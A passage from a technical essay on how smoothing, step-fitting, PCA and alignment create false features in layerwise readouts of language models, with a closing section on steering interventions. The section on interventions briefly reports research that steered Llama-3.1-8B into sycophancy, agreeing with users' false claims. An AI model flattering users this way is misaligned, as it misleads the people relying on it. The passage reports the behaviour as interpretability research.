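The first term on the right is the error to minimise, and σ² does not depend on λ. The covariance makes a fit look better than it is, because an estimate that copies the layer's own error lands closer to the raw value. If the errors are independent, the covariance comes only from the weight that the estimate gives to the layer's own raw value, and the denominator of GCV compensates for it. The covariance is larger than the denominator allows for when errors are correlated, because neighbouring layers then contain some of the same error.

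A flat curve makes the problem easy to see because a wider window is always better. The table compares the actual errors of three moving averages with their expected GCV scores, in units of σ² and away from the ends of the curve. Each score should be roughly the actual error plus one, because GCV compares the smoothed values with the raw values, which have their own noise.

| Window | Independent errors: actual | GCV | Fading correlation: actual | GCV |
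|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 0.33 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 5 layers | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 7 layers | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

GCV ranks the windows correctly when the errors are independent, but when the correlation between errors decays by a factor of 0.8 per layer, it reverses the ranking and favours the narrowest window. The correlated errors form smooth bumps several layers wide, which can't be distinguished from real features in a single curve. *A Priori Denoising Strategies for Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* describes the same failure, in which GCV filters out only the uncorrelated part of the noise.

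If the correlation is 0.8 at every distance, the scores are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.23. They rank the smoothers correctly, because no smoother changes an error that shifts the whole curve. But the scores should be above 1.8, so they make the curve look far more accurate than it is.

*Kernel Regression in the Presence of Correlated Errors* (De Brabanter et al., 2011) tested cross-validation on a simulated curve of 200 points. As the correlation between neighbouring errors rose from 0 to 0.61, the smoothing width from ordinary cross-validation fell from 18 points to 1.4. A version that also leaves out each point's neighbours gave a width of 26. In theory the width should grow, because short-range positive correlation leaves more noise for a wide window to remove. Leaving out neighbours is less practical with 32 layers, because leaving out a layer and four on each side discards over a quarter of the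 curve.

Carmack and colleagues instead correct the denominator, replacing tr(S) with tr(2SC − SCS′), where C is the correlation matrix of the errors. For the flat curve with fading correlation, this restores the correct order. In their simulations, ordinary and generalised cross-validation often had errors several times those of the other methods, so they left both out of the summary. When C was unknown, they estimated it from the residuals left after removing a rough trend. In some settings, part of the trend remained and was mistaken for correlation, which led to too much smoothing. Researchers studying layers can avoid this problem by estimating C from the differences between prompts.

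Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, found a similar need to know the correlation structure when regressing on many predictors. Their corrected GCV is exact for large problems, but only if the noise has the same correlations as the data points.

### Holding out prompts instead of layers

There is a way to choose λ that needs no model of the correlation. Errors at neighbouring layers are related, but independently drawn prompts are unrelated to each other. A researcher can therefore hide a prompt's whole curve, fit the average of the remaining curves, and measure how well the fit predicts the hidden one:

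CV(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_ℓ [z(i, ℓ) − f̂₋ᵢ(ℓ)]²

Here z(i, ℓ) is the readout for prompt i at layer ℓ, and f̂₋ᵢ is the fit without prompt i. The expected score is the variation of a single prompt around the true average, which does not depend on λ, plus the squared error of the fit. The covariance term is zero because prompt i was not used in the fit. For a fixed λ and fixed weights, the score takes little computation because the matrix S stays the same, so each f̂₋ᵢ is S times the average of the other n − 1 curves.

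In the worked example with 100 questions and a correlation of 0.8, the total squared error is 0.068 for the raw curve and 0.118 for the five-layer average. The raw curve's expected score is also lower, by about 0.05, so this method would on average correctly favor the raw curve.

Statisticians have long used the method in studies that measure each person repeatedly. Hart and Wehrly (1993), in *Consistency of cross-validation when the data are curves*, proved that leaving out whole curves gives the best amount of smoothing as the number of curves grows, for Gaussian curves and moving-average smoothers with variable weights. Xu and Huang (2012), in *Asymptotic optimality and efficient computation of the leave-subject-out cross-validation*, proved a similar result for penalised splines. Their result holds even when the fit uses a wrong guess for the correlation between a subject's readings,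 as long as no one subject dominates the fit and the number of readings per subject does not grow too fast relative to the number of subjects. A study with 32 layers and several hundred prompts is close to the situation these theorems describe.

The held-out prompts must be independent of the rest. *Sparse Longitudinal Functional Principal Component Analysis for Episodic Ambulatory Behavioral Assessments* (2026) analyzes people who make several visits, with one curve per visit. It leaves out all of a person's visits at once, because leaving out only one would keep that person's other visits in the fit. Prompts written from one template should likewise be left out together. Like a bootstrap over test prompts, the held-out score does not measure lens bias or the error from training a probe.

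### The first and last layers

A five-layer window centred on layer 1 contains only layers 1 to 3, because there are no earlier layers. If the readout rises by 0.02 per layer, the average of those three estimates the value at layer 2, which is 0.02 too high for layer 1. In the middle of the curve, a steady slope causes no bias because the lower values on one side of the window cancel the higher values on the other.

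Fitting a straight line within the window instead of averaging corrects for the slope but leaves more variance. With independent errors, a line through layers 1 to 5 reduces the variance to 20% of its raw value at layer 3, but only to 60% at layer 1. The second-difference smoother also reduces variance less at the ends. With λ = 10, the raw value at the first or last layer has a 55% weight in its own smoothed estimate, and the variance falls to 46% of its raw value. In the middle layers, the weight is 21% and the variance falls to 15%.

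A smooth fit is also most likely to be wrong at the first and last layers. Shibata and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested sharply change the direction of the state at the last layer. If a readout is flat until it jumps at the last layer, a curve fitted with λ = 10 reaches 34% of the jump's height one layer early and only 55% at the last layer. Reporting the raw values for the first and last few layers avoids this error.

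### What linear smoothers cannot do

The moving average and the second-difference smoother are both *linear*, meaning that each estimate is a weighted sum of the raw values, with weights that do not depend on those values. For a given λ, a linear smoother therefore smooths the layers around a jump as much as those on a flat stretch.

This limits how much it can gain from a longer curve. For a moving average over m layers and a single jump, the total squared bias is H²(m² − 1)/(12m), which gives (2/5)H² for m = 5. With independent errors, the mean squared error per layer is then approximately

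σ²/m + H²m/(12L)

Widening the window shrinks the variance term and increases the bias term. The best width is √(12Lσ²)/H, which leaves an error of Hσ/√(3L). Quadrupling the number of layers, L, only halves this error.

*Total Variation Classes Beyond 1d* (Sadhanala, Wang and Tibshirani, 2016) reviews a theorem by Donoho and Johnstone that extends this to all linear smoothers, including splines. The theorem covers curves whose absolute changes from point to point add up to no more than a fixed amount, however unevenly they occur. In the worst case, the error of the best linear smoother shrinks as L^(−1/2), while the error of the best method of any kind shrinks as L^(−2/3). The fused lasso, which penalises absolute changes, achieves the faster rate. For curves with only a few jumps, Lin and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at a rate close to 1/L.

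Linear smoothers are optimal when the changes are spread evenly along the curve. Sadhanala and colleagues point out that, for one-dimensional curves, the fused lasso also achieves the optimal rate in this case, so by this standard its ability to handle jumps doesn't make it worse on smooth curves.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of points grows, with independent noise, so it says little about a model with 32 layers. The worked example can be calculated directly. This table gives the total squared error over all layers for 100 questions:

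| Estimate | Independent errors | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Three-layer average | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| Five-layer average | 0.074 | 0.118 |
| One average on each side of the jump | 0.004 | 0.055 |

The last row assumes that the researcher knows where the jump is. The jump here is more than eight times the standard error at one layer, so an exhaustive search would almost always find it if the errors were independent. A step fit would then have less than a tenth of the error of either moving average. With correlated errors, even knowing exactly where the jump is reduces the total error by only 19%, because nearly all the remaining error is a shift shared by the layers.

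### A double peak in an 80-layer model

Real curves can also contain dips that a smoother would remove. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B short texts such as "A church and organ" and trained probes at each of its 80 layers. In four experiments, the probes predicted whether an object belonged in a scene, whether two objects were related, whether an animal would eat a food, or whether an analogy was valid. Accuracy in all four peaked around layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. The double peak was clearest in what the attention and MLP modules add to the residual stream. It did not occur in a 28-layer Llama model.

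Some of the datasets were small, with 60 word pairs in one experiment and 50 analogies in another, and errors shared between layers can easily create a broad bump in a single curve. Such errors are much less likely to create the same dip in four experiments. The double peak also appeared in Qwen2.5-72B, another 80-layer model, but not in the larger DeepSeek-V2.5. Its cause is unclear. Bogdan also placed about 100 words of filler after the short texts and trained probes on the last word. The accuracy of these probes rose over the layers where the other probes dipped, which suggests the model may be processing longer-range information there.

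The peaks are about 15 layers apart, so we can treat the dip as part of a wave with that period. A five-layer average keeps 83% of the wave's height, a 13-layer average keeps 15%, and a 15-layer average removes it. Thirteen layers in an 80-layer model cover about the same fraction of the depth as five layers in a 32-layer model. By the same scaling, λ = 10 in the 32-layer model corresponds to a λ of about 390 in the 80-layer model, which would leave only 8% of the wave. A researcher who scaled a reasonable setting from the smaller model in this way would see one broad hump.

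Other models also show dips in the middle of the network. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) measured how well each layer's states served as sentence representations in models from several families, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. It reports a dip in performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity at about 40% to 60% of depth, although in models trained specifically for embeddings the dip was more of a plateau. Probes for the identity of the input token also did worst around the middle. A smoother that spans a fifth of the network would largely remove such a dip.

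Smoothing is easier to defend for other jagged curves from Rizwan and colleagues. When they grouped sentences into clusters, small changes in the states could move sentences from one cluster to another, so scores jumped between neighbouring layers. These jumps come from the scoring method, and averaging over repeated clusterings would reduce any part caused by random starting points more directly than smoothing.

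By contrast, Bogdan found a zigzag between adjacent layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama that probably isn't noise. In the second half of the network, the accuracy of probes on the attention outputs tended to rise and fall at the same layers across experiments. A three-layer average would shrink a regular zigzag to a third of its height and turn its peaks into troughs. On a single curve, the zigzag would look just like noise, and only the other experiments show that it repeats.

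## How smoothing and step-fitting create features the model does not have

Smoothing can flatten a real dip, such as the one Bogdan found, and add peaks and trends that the model does not have. Step fits, alignment and rules for finding an onset layer can do the same. The simplest test is to apply each method to data without features, such as pure noise, a random walk or a straight line, because any feature in the result then comes from the method.

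### Waves from averaged noise

If a readout has the same true value at every layer and its errors are independent, five-layer averages at neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.8 because they share four of their five errors. For example, the average at layer 10 uses the raw values from layers 8 to 12, and the average at layer 11 uses those from layers 9 to 13. The correlation falls to 0.6 for averages two layers apart, 0.4 for three, 0.2 for four and zero for five or more. *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937) gives the general rule that neighbouring sums or averages of n independent values have a correlation of (n − 1)/n.

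This correlation turns noise into waves. If the errors are Gaussian and neighbouring values have correlation r, the probability that the curve crosses its mean between two layers is

arccos(r) / π

In pure noise, the raw values at neighbouring layers have a correlation r of zero, so the curve crosses its mean every two layers on average and a full wave takes about four layers. With a five-layer average, the probability of a crossing between neighbouring layers falls to 0.205 and a full wave takes about ten layers, so a 32-layer curve shows about three broad waves. The second-difference smoother with λ = 10 raises r to about 0.95 and stretches the waves to about 19 layers, so the same noise typically rises and falls once or twice over the whole network. Smoothing also makes the waves smaller than the raw noise, but plotting software usually scales the vertical axis to fit the curve, which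 makes them look larger.

Slutzky demonstrated the effect with the last digits of numbers from a Soviet government lottery. He summed them ten at a time, which produced irregular waves, and plotted the result next to an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. The two curves look very similar. Economists call this the Slutzky–Yule effect.

Sampling errors that layers share have a similar effect even without smoothing. If the correlation between errors is multiplied by 0.8 for each layer of separation, the raw curve crosses its mean as often as a five-layer average of independent errors does. Smoothing this curve makes it more misleading, because it removes small irregularities that might have helped the reader see that the broad waves were also noise.

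### Correlations between unrelated curves

Researchers often ask whether two curves over depth, such as probe accuracy and the effect of steering, rise and fall together. The usual test treats the layers as independent observations. With 32 layers, a correlation beyond about ±0.35 is significant at the 5% level.

Smoothed values are not independent, so a curve contains fewer independent observations than layers. If both curves have correlation r(k) between values k layers apart, the effective number is approximately

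n / (1 + 2 Σ r(k)²)

For five-layer averages, the sum is 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 1.2, which gives 32/3.4, or about 9 independent observations. The 5% significance threshold for a correlation rises from 0.35 to about 0.65. Someone who keeps using 0.35 will find a significant correlation in about a third of pairs of unrelated curves. The second-difference smoother at λ = 10 leaves only about six independent observations, which raises the threshold to roughly 0.8.

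Curves that change gradually have this problem even without smoothing. Wang and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.55 between probing and steering in three multimodal models. All three correlations would pass the usual test, but none would pass if neighbouring values on those curves were as closely related as those of a five-layer average.

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, gives an extreme example. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate. By the usual formula for 46 observations, this is more than six standard errors from zero. But both series mostly fell over time, so their successive values were far from independent.

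Yule then considered two sine waves a quarter of a period apart. Their correlation is zero over a full period, but close to 1 or −1 over a short stretch, where each wave is almost a straight line. Among short stretches picked at random, correlations near 1 or −1 are the most common and those near zero the rarest. Many layerwise readouts are like these short stretches because they rise over most of the network. Correlating the raw changes from one layer to the next removes a steady trend but makes the comparison noisier.

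### The dispute over the Hodrick–Prescott filter

Economists call the second-difference smoother the Hodrick–Prescott filter. They usually subtract the smooth trend it produces from a series such as national income and treat the remainder as the business cycle. Researchers do much the same when they subtract a smooth trend from a readout to see which layers stand out.

Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, argues that the remainder often contains patterns that the filter itself created. His main test case is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random change. The remainder's values are still predictable from one another, because each is a weighted sum of past and future changes, with weights that depend only on λ.

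We can calculate the length of the resulting cycles. For a wave with a period of P observations, let q = 2 − 2cos(2π/P). A random walk contains waves of every period, with variance proportional to 1/q. The filter leaves a fraction λq²/(1 + λq²) of each wave's height in the remainder, so the variance there is proportional to

λ² q³ / (1 + λq²)²

The Hodrick-Prescott filter fits a smooth trend to a series, and a larger λ makes the trend smoother. Subtracting this trend from a random walk leaves fluctuations that are strongest at the frequency ω where (2 − 2cos ω)² = 3/λ. With λ = 1,600, the standard choice for quarterly data, the dominant cycle lasts about 30 quarters. A researcher who used λ = 10 on a random-walk readout would see bumps about eight layers apart, although the readout has no preferred period.

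A logit-lens curve of log-odds would follow a random walk if the layers' additions were unrelated, so a random walk is a reasonable comparison. For a single prompt these additions are exact, and the bumps are real departures from the fitted trend, but their regular spacing comes from the filter.

Hamilton also applied the filter to American share prices and consumer spending from 1950 to 2016. In each series, past quarterly changes barely predicted later ones. After filtering, both series became highly predictable from their own past values and from each other's. Hamilton concludes that these patterns came from the filter rather than the data.

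Hamilton also objects that the fitted trend uses later observations, which gives it an artificial ability to predict them. Similarly, smoothing a jump across layers makes the curve start to rise too early. This matters for any claim that one readout rises before another, especially if the two are smoothed by different amounts.

The third complaint is that λ is usually set too high. The filter is optimal only for one kind of series, and the best λ for that series is the variance of the deviations from the trend divided by the variance of the changes in the trend's slope, as in Biessy's interpretation. Hamilton estimated this ratio for common economic series and got about 1 or lower, instead of the usual 1,600. With λ = 1, the trend would hardly differ from the raw data.

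Hamilton's alternative uses a regression to predict each value from four consecutive earlier values, the last of them usually two years earlier, and treats the prediction error as the cycle. Moura replies that this method's trend lags several observations behind the data and that its results depend heavily on a setting the user chooses arbitrarily. Moura sees the method as a complement to the older filter, not a clear improvement.

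Moura's first objection is serious for layers, because a lag of several layers would spoil any estimate of an onset. The regression also needs earlier values to predict from, so with a gap of eight layers it gives no result for the first 11. Hamilton's criticism of the filter therefore carries over to layerwise readouts better than the proposed replacement does. Unlike economists, researchers studying models can also collect more data by running more prompts, and see whether the same bumps return.

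### Straight paths from random walks

The examples so far concern curves of single numbers. Smoothing the states themselves has a further effect, which is to make their path look straighter. Write u(ℓ) = h(ℓ) − h(ℓ−1) for the update at layer ℓ. The turning angle between two successive updates is

κ(ℓ) = arccos( u(ℓ) · u(ℓ+1) / (‖u(ℓ)‖ ‖u(ℓ+1)‖) )

An angle of zero means the path continues straight ahead. If the updates are independent and have no preferred direction, the path is a random walk. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the angle between them typically differs from 90 degrees by less than one degree. A random walk in such a space therefore turns by nearly 90 degrees at every layer.

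Now replace each state by the average of the states from two layers before to two layers after. One step of the averaged path is

[u(ℓ−1) + u(ℓ) + u(ℓ+1) + u(ℓ+2) + u(ℓ+3)] / 5

The next step contains four of the same updates. If all updates are equally long, the cosine of the angle between the two steps is 0.8, so the angle is about 37 degrees. Each step is also 1/√5, or about 45%, as long as before. Smoothing has turned a random walk with right-angled turns into a path of short steps and gentle bends, which looks like support for the view that depth is continuous.

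Steps of the averaged path that are five or more layers apart share no updates and are still perpendicular, so the averaging has not given the updates a common direction. In real models, the line-shape scores that Aubry and colleagues measured imply a typical angle of about 88 degrees between two steps of a path. Smoothing the states of such a model would therefore hide one of the main facts about them, which is that the steps between them are nearly perpendicular.

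### Does a harder task bend the path more?

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* uses turning angles to study what a model is doing. It covers GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 30 prompts in each of five families. Depending on the model, turning angles averaged 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees) for prompts that require several steps of reasoning and 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15 to 18 degrees) for small variations in wording, with analogies in between. The paper suggests that curvature measures task complexity without requiring a probe.

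All these angles are far below 90 degrees, and averaging probably explains part of the difference. The study averages each layer's states over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose that a share s of the squared length of every token's update lies along one direction, the same for all tokens and for neighbouring layers, and that the rest is independent. After averaging n tokens, the common part keeps its length while the rest largely cancels, so

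cos κ = s / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With s = 0.2, a single token turns by 78 degrees per layer, but an average over ten tokens turns by 44 degrees. For the study's prompts, the formula gives angles from 56 degrees at 5 tokens down to 38 degrees at 15, even if the model treats every token the same way. Prompt length can therefore change the measured curvature substantially, and the study does not describe matching lengths between families.

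This doesn't show that length produced the result. Under the formula, longer prompts have straighter paths, so if the reasoning prompts were longer, averaging would have reduced their curvature and hidden part of a real difference. Other effects could work the other way. For example, states at the start of a text are often atypical, and they count for more in the average of a short prompt. Also, according to the method description, the study used the last content token instead of an average for single-word concepts such as "cat". If this applied to some of the wording variations, the comparison was partly between two different readouts.

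The study's controls address some of these doubts. In an untrained copy of each model, the families' curvatures differed by less than 0.05 radians (p = 0.41), so the architecture and the number of tokens alone probably don't produce the difference seen in the trained models. Length or vocabulary could still have an effect that depends on trained weights. Trained models may well process the first token or common words differently, and in the untrained models the states barely changed direction from layer to layer.

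Another control shuffles the order of the layers before computing the measures. For curvature, the expected turning angle after shuffling is 120 degrees (2.09 radians) for every prompt and every model. Any three states that become neighbours form a triangle, and the turning angle at the middle state is 180 degrees minus the interior angle there. Each of the three is equally likely to end up in the middle, and the interior angles of a triangle average 60 degrees. Differences between families therefore disappear on average whether or not curvature is related to reasoning, so this control is no evidence that it is.

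The reported numbers may also be unreliable. One figure shows how the two meanings of an ambiguous word separate with depth, and its caption attributes the main ratio to "mock data". The abstract says that all effects "vanish" under the controls, while the conclusion says that they "survive" them. The abstract may only mean that the control data lack the effects. The code is public, so others can rerun the study with prompts of equal length and a single rule for choosing tokens. Until someone does, the link between curvature and difficulty is an interesting hypothesis with weak support.

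### Components that are always waves

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to turn a path of states into a picture, usually a plot of the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the picture for a random walk with many steps and far more dimensions than steps. At step t of n, the position along component k is proportional to

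cos(πkt / n)

and component k accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

The first component moves steadily from one extreme to the other. The second moves away from its starting value, turns around halfway and returns. Since cos 2x = 2cos² x − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. This plot can easily be read as showing one process that develops steadily with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and fades. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* reports that people have interpreted real layerwise activations this way. It also plots the first two components of random walks in increasing numbers of dimensions. The plot looks random with 5 dimensions, but with 500 it is an elegant curve.

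Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the result holds for steps drawn from any distribution with mean zero, provided that the steps vary in many more directions than there are steps. Adding momentum or a pull towards a central point changes each component's share of the variance but leaves the components wave-shaped. With a constant drift, the first component of a long walk follows the drift and the others behave as before. When they applied PCA to the weights of an image classifier, ResNet-50, over the course of training, the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift.

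Smoothness in time or space is enough to make PCA produce oscillating components, even when nothing in the system oscillates. Signals that are shifted copies of one another have the same effect. Very different datasets can therefore have nearly the same components. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a paper by Shinn on these "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording add that more specialised methods can also find false structure, such as jPCA, which looks for rotations in neural activity and can find them where there are none.

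The effect of shifts matters for functional PCA. Suppose all prompts have the same S-shaped curve z, but prompt i is τ(i) layers late. For small delays,

z(ℓ − τ(i)) ≈ z(ℓ) − τ(i) z′(ℓ) + ½ τ(i)² z″(ℓ)

The slope z′ is a hump at the middle of the rise, and z″ is a bump followed by a dip. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* uses this expansion to explain why some components of its neural recordings look like derivatives of the main one. The prompts differ only in when they rise, but someone applying the method to layers could mistake the hump for a brief process that is active around layer 16 in some prompts and suppressed in others.

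Large shifts and abrupt changes also produce waves. Suppose each prompt's readout jumps once from 0 to 1, and the jump is equally likely at any depth. The covariance between the readouts at relative depths a and b, with a < b, is then a(1 − b). The components of this covariance are the waves sin(πka), and their shares of the variance are again 6/(π²k²). These curves therefore have the same series of shares as a random walk, and the components do not show that each curve has exactly one jump.

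A turn in a PCA plot is not by itself evidence that a process has stages, because random walks also produce turns. Its position could be evidence, however, if it differs from where a comparable random walk turns. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* argues that when a process has real stages, PCA tends to line up the turn of the second component with the middle of the development. The curved paths that Fernando and Guitchounts obtained by compressing states to two numbers need a similar comparison, although they used an autoencoder instead of PCA.

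### Steps from slopes

Step-fitting has the opposite bias from smoothing and can make a steady slope look like a series of jumps. The best fit of two flat segments to a straight line over 32 layers puts a jump in the middle and accounts for 75% of the line's variation. Four segments account for 94%. In general, K equal segments leave about 1/K² of the variation unexplained, so a step fit can score very well on a steady slope. A straight line also accounts for 75% of the variation in a curve with one central jump. A high score for either model is therefore weak evidence for that model unless the other scores clearly worse.

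The fused lasso penalises only the total height of the jumps, so within a rising stretch its fit is the closest curve to the data that never falls. Wherever noise makes the raw values fall, this curve merges them into a flat segment. Take six layers in the middle of a long rise, where true accuracy increases by two points per layer:

| Layer | True value | Raw value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
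| 11 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| 13 | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| 14 | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| 15 | 58% | 60% | 59.5% |
| 16 | 60% | 59% | 59.5% |

The errors are no more than three points, yet the fit has a three-layer plateau followed by a jump of 6.5 points. Another sample of prompts would put the plateau elsewhere. Rojas and Wahlberg call the false jumps that arise between two rises the "stair-case problem". Long segments do not solve it, since it occurred in their simulation even though each level lasted at least 1,000 points.

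Aligning curves before averaging can create a step as well. Suppose that every prompt's readout rises by 0.02 per layer on average, and that the actual change at each layer varies independently around this with a standard deviation of 0.03. No layer is special. A researcher now finds the largest single-layer rise in each curve, shifts the curves so that these rises coincide, and averages them. The largest of 31 independent Gaussian values is on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the aligned curve jumps by

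0.02 + 2.06 × 0.03 ≈ 0.08

at the point of alignment and rises by about 0.018 per layer everywhere else. The jump is more than four times as steep as the rest of the curve, and adding prompts only makes it clearer. Locating the switch with a different readout avoids this only if the two readouts do not share the same chance variation.

Many studies summarise a curve by its onset layer. A common rule takes the first layer at which the readout has covered half the distance from its lowest to its highest value. If accuracy climbs in a straight line from 30% at layer 1 to 92% at layer 32, the rule returns layer 17. With a standard error of two points on each accuracy, the result will usually stay within a layer or two of that, so it looks precise. If the researcher had read only the first 24 layers, however, the same rule would have returned layer 13. The half-rise layer fairly describes the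 middle of a rise, but calling it an onset requires evidence that the rise is short, such as a small number of layers between 10% and 90% of the full height. On this line, that part of the rise takes about 25 layers.

### Checking a feature before believing it

The best protection against these artefacts is to run the entire analysis on artificial data that lack the feature in question but otherwise resemble the real data. The researcher should first reduce the feature to a number, such as the depth of the deepest dip or the size of the largest jump, and then repeat every step on each artificial dataset, including the choice of λ and any alignment. If the analysis chose the most striking layer, it must do so again each time. The p-value is

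(1 + number of artificial datasets that score at least as high) / (1 + number of artificial datasets)

With 199 datasets, it can be as low as 0.005. The artificial data have to suit the claim:

| Claim | Artificial data for comparison |
|---|---|
| The average curve has a dip | A curve without the dip, plus deviations from the mean taken from whole prompts at random |
| Neighbouring updates point in similar directions | The model's own updates, added up in shuffled order |
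| The principal components show stages | The model's own updates, each with a random sign, added up again |
| The readout has an onset | A straight line between the first and last values, with the same sampling errors |
| Two curves rise and fall together | The first curve paired with curves for unrelated properties of the same model |

Shuffling the updates, unlike shuffling the states as the trajectory-geometry study did, preserves the start, the end and the length of every step. If the real path turns less sharply than the shuffled ones, neighbouring layers move the state in more similar directions than distant layers do. Giving the updates random signs preserves their lengths but removes any common drift, so it produces a random walk with the model's own step sizes. Components of the real path that look the same in this random walk are not evidence of stages.

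A test for structure can give a false positive if its baseline is poorly chosen. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests resampling the data to break their correlations and then repeating the PCA. The resampled data would lack the memory that makes a random walk smooth, so a random walk would differ strongly from them and be mistaken for structure.

The next safeguard is to show the result for many values of λ instead of one. The statisticians Chaudhuri and Marron devised a display for this called *SiZer*. For layers, it would be a map with depth on one axis and the amount of smoothing on the other. The colour of each point would show whether the smoothed curve is rising significantly there, falling significantly, or neither. When every prompt has a whole curve, the researcher can estimate the standard error of the slope by smoothing each prompt's curve, computing its slope at each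 layer, and dividing the standard deviation of these slopes across prompts by the square root of the number of prompts. This accounts for errors that layers share, but the significance threshold should also allow for the many layers and values of λ in the map.

SiZer tests the slope of the smoothed curve, so a significant rise at layer 12 under heavy smoothing may come from a jump at layer 15. Reading the map from heavy to light smoothing distinguishes a jump from a steady slope, because the jump narrows to a single layer while the slope stays wide and eventually fades into the noise. For one prompt read with the logit lens, there is no sampling error to test against, but checking which features depend on λ is still useful. In either case, the plot should include the raw value at every layer, because a smooth line alone does not show how closely it fits the data.

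Finally, the researcher should look for the feature again in new prompts. Suppose an average curve could show a dip at any of 30 places, but the model has no dips. Testing each place at the 5% level will produce about 1.5 false dips in the first sample. Each has a 5% chance of recurring in an independent sample, so on average fewer than 0.1 will pass both tests. The researcher has to fix the layer, the direction of the effect and λ before seeing the new data.

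Testing on new prompts cannot replace testing on artificial data, because the method produces many artefacts whatever the prompts are. These include wave-shaped components, aligned steps, half-rise layers and the gentle turns of a smoothed path. Other artefacts, such as a wave from averaged noise or the jumps of a false staircase, do move to different layers when the prompts change.

The 39-point jump that Rana found in Llama-3.1-8B does not depend on smoothing, because it appears between the raw values of two neighbouring layers. If the share rose steadily from zero to its maximum, it would gain only about three points per layer, and with a few hundred questions, sampling error could not produce a 39-point jump from such a steady rise.

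## Testing an inferred trajectory by intervening on the model

The jump in Llama-3.1-8B is a real feature of the readout, but a readout can change at a layer without affecting the model's answer. Interventions can test whether the change affects the answer, as long as the researcher first works out what the curve implies about the model's behaviour.

### From a fitted curve to a prediction

A fitted curve can predict the layer where an intervention should start to work, how many layers its effect takes to reach full size, and which direction of change in the state should produce which answer. Suppose a readout is flat except for a jump at layer 10. A step fit implies that pushing the state towards another answer does nothing at layer 8 and works at layer 10. The second-difference smoother with λ = 10 turns the jump into a slope that is 22% of the way up at layer 8 and only 60% at layer 10.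 If an intervention's effect is proportional to the curve's height, the smoothed curve predicts that the effect at layer 8 should be more than a third of the effect at layer 10.

Proportionality between the fitted trajectory and the causal profile is an assumption, and it may not hold, because the layers that are best for probing are often not the best for steering. But the researcher still has to specify in advance how the two curves should be related, because otherwise almost any causal profile can be reconciled with almost any fit.

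Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring an intervention's effect by the difference between two answers' scores before the softmax, rather than by the probability of one answer. If a word starts with a probability of 0.03, no intervention can lower it by more than 0.03, so an edit that strongly suppresses the word appears to have little effect.

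The same intervention can move different outcomes in opposite directions. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claims. At one steering strength, the model became less likely to label a transcript as sycophantic, while the sycophancy of its own replies rose from about 1 to over 9 on a ten-point scale. The replies also became much less coherent.

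### Moving states between answers

Rana's experiment on factual questions is a good model for such a test. After finding the layer where states begin to cluster around answer centroids, Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and changed the state at the last position of the prompt to

h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

where c_given is the centroid of the model's wrong answer and c_right is the centroid of the right one. The model then wrote its reply as usual. Each run changed the state at a single layer. Rana tested seven layers per model, the first about a fifth of the way through the network and the last about nine tenths, on 121 to 233 wrong answers.

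At every tested depth before the jump in the readout, the moves corrected 0% to 1% of the wrong answers. From the jump onwards, later moves worked more often:

| Model | Readout jumps at layer | Last tested layer before the jump | First tested layer from the jump on | Corrected at 90% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 11 | 16 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 17 | 20 | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 25 | 29 | 97% |
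| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 8 | 10 | 83% |

The readout therefore predicted, to within two to five layers, where the effect would begin. The test can't be more precise because Rana did not try the layers in between.

Two controls show that the direction of the move matters. At 90% of the model's depth, random moves of the same length changed the reply in 14% to 34% of cases but produced the right answer in only 2% to 4%. Moves towards the centroid of a third answer, chosen at random, produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases. Rana also moved correctly answered questions towards another answer's centroid, and the model switched to that answer in 68% to 89% of cases.

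The size of the moves could confound this comparison, because centroids lie further apart in later layers. Full moves are 3% to 5% of the state's length at the first tested layer and 42% to 49% at the last. Rana therefore compared moves of similar size on either side of the jump. At the last tested depth before the jump, full moves of 5% to 8% of the state's length corrected 0% to 1% of the answers. At the first tested depth at or after the jump, half moves of 6% to 8% corrected 4% to 16%. The 4% represents fewer than ten questions, but the moves at the later depth corrected more answers in all four models.

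In Llama-3.2-1B, Rana also enlarged the moves at early layers. A move of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of 224 wrong answers at layer 10, but at most 2% at layers 3, 6 and 8. At those three layers, a move of 44% corrected at most 4%, no more than a random move of the same size did.

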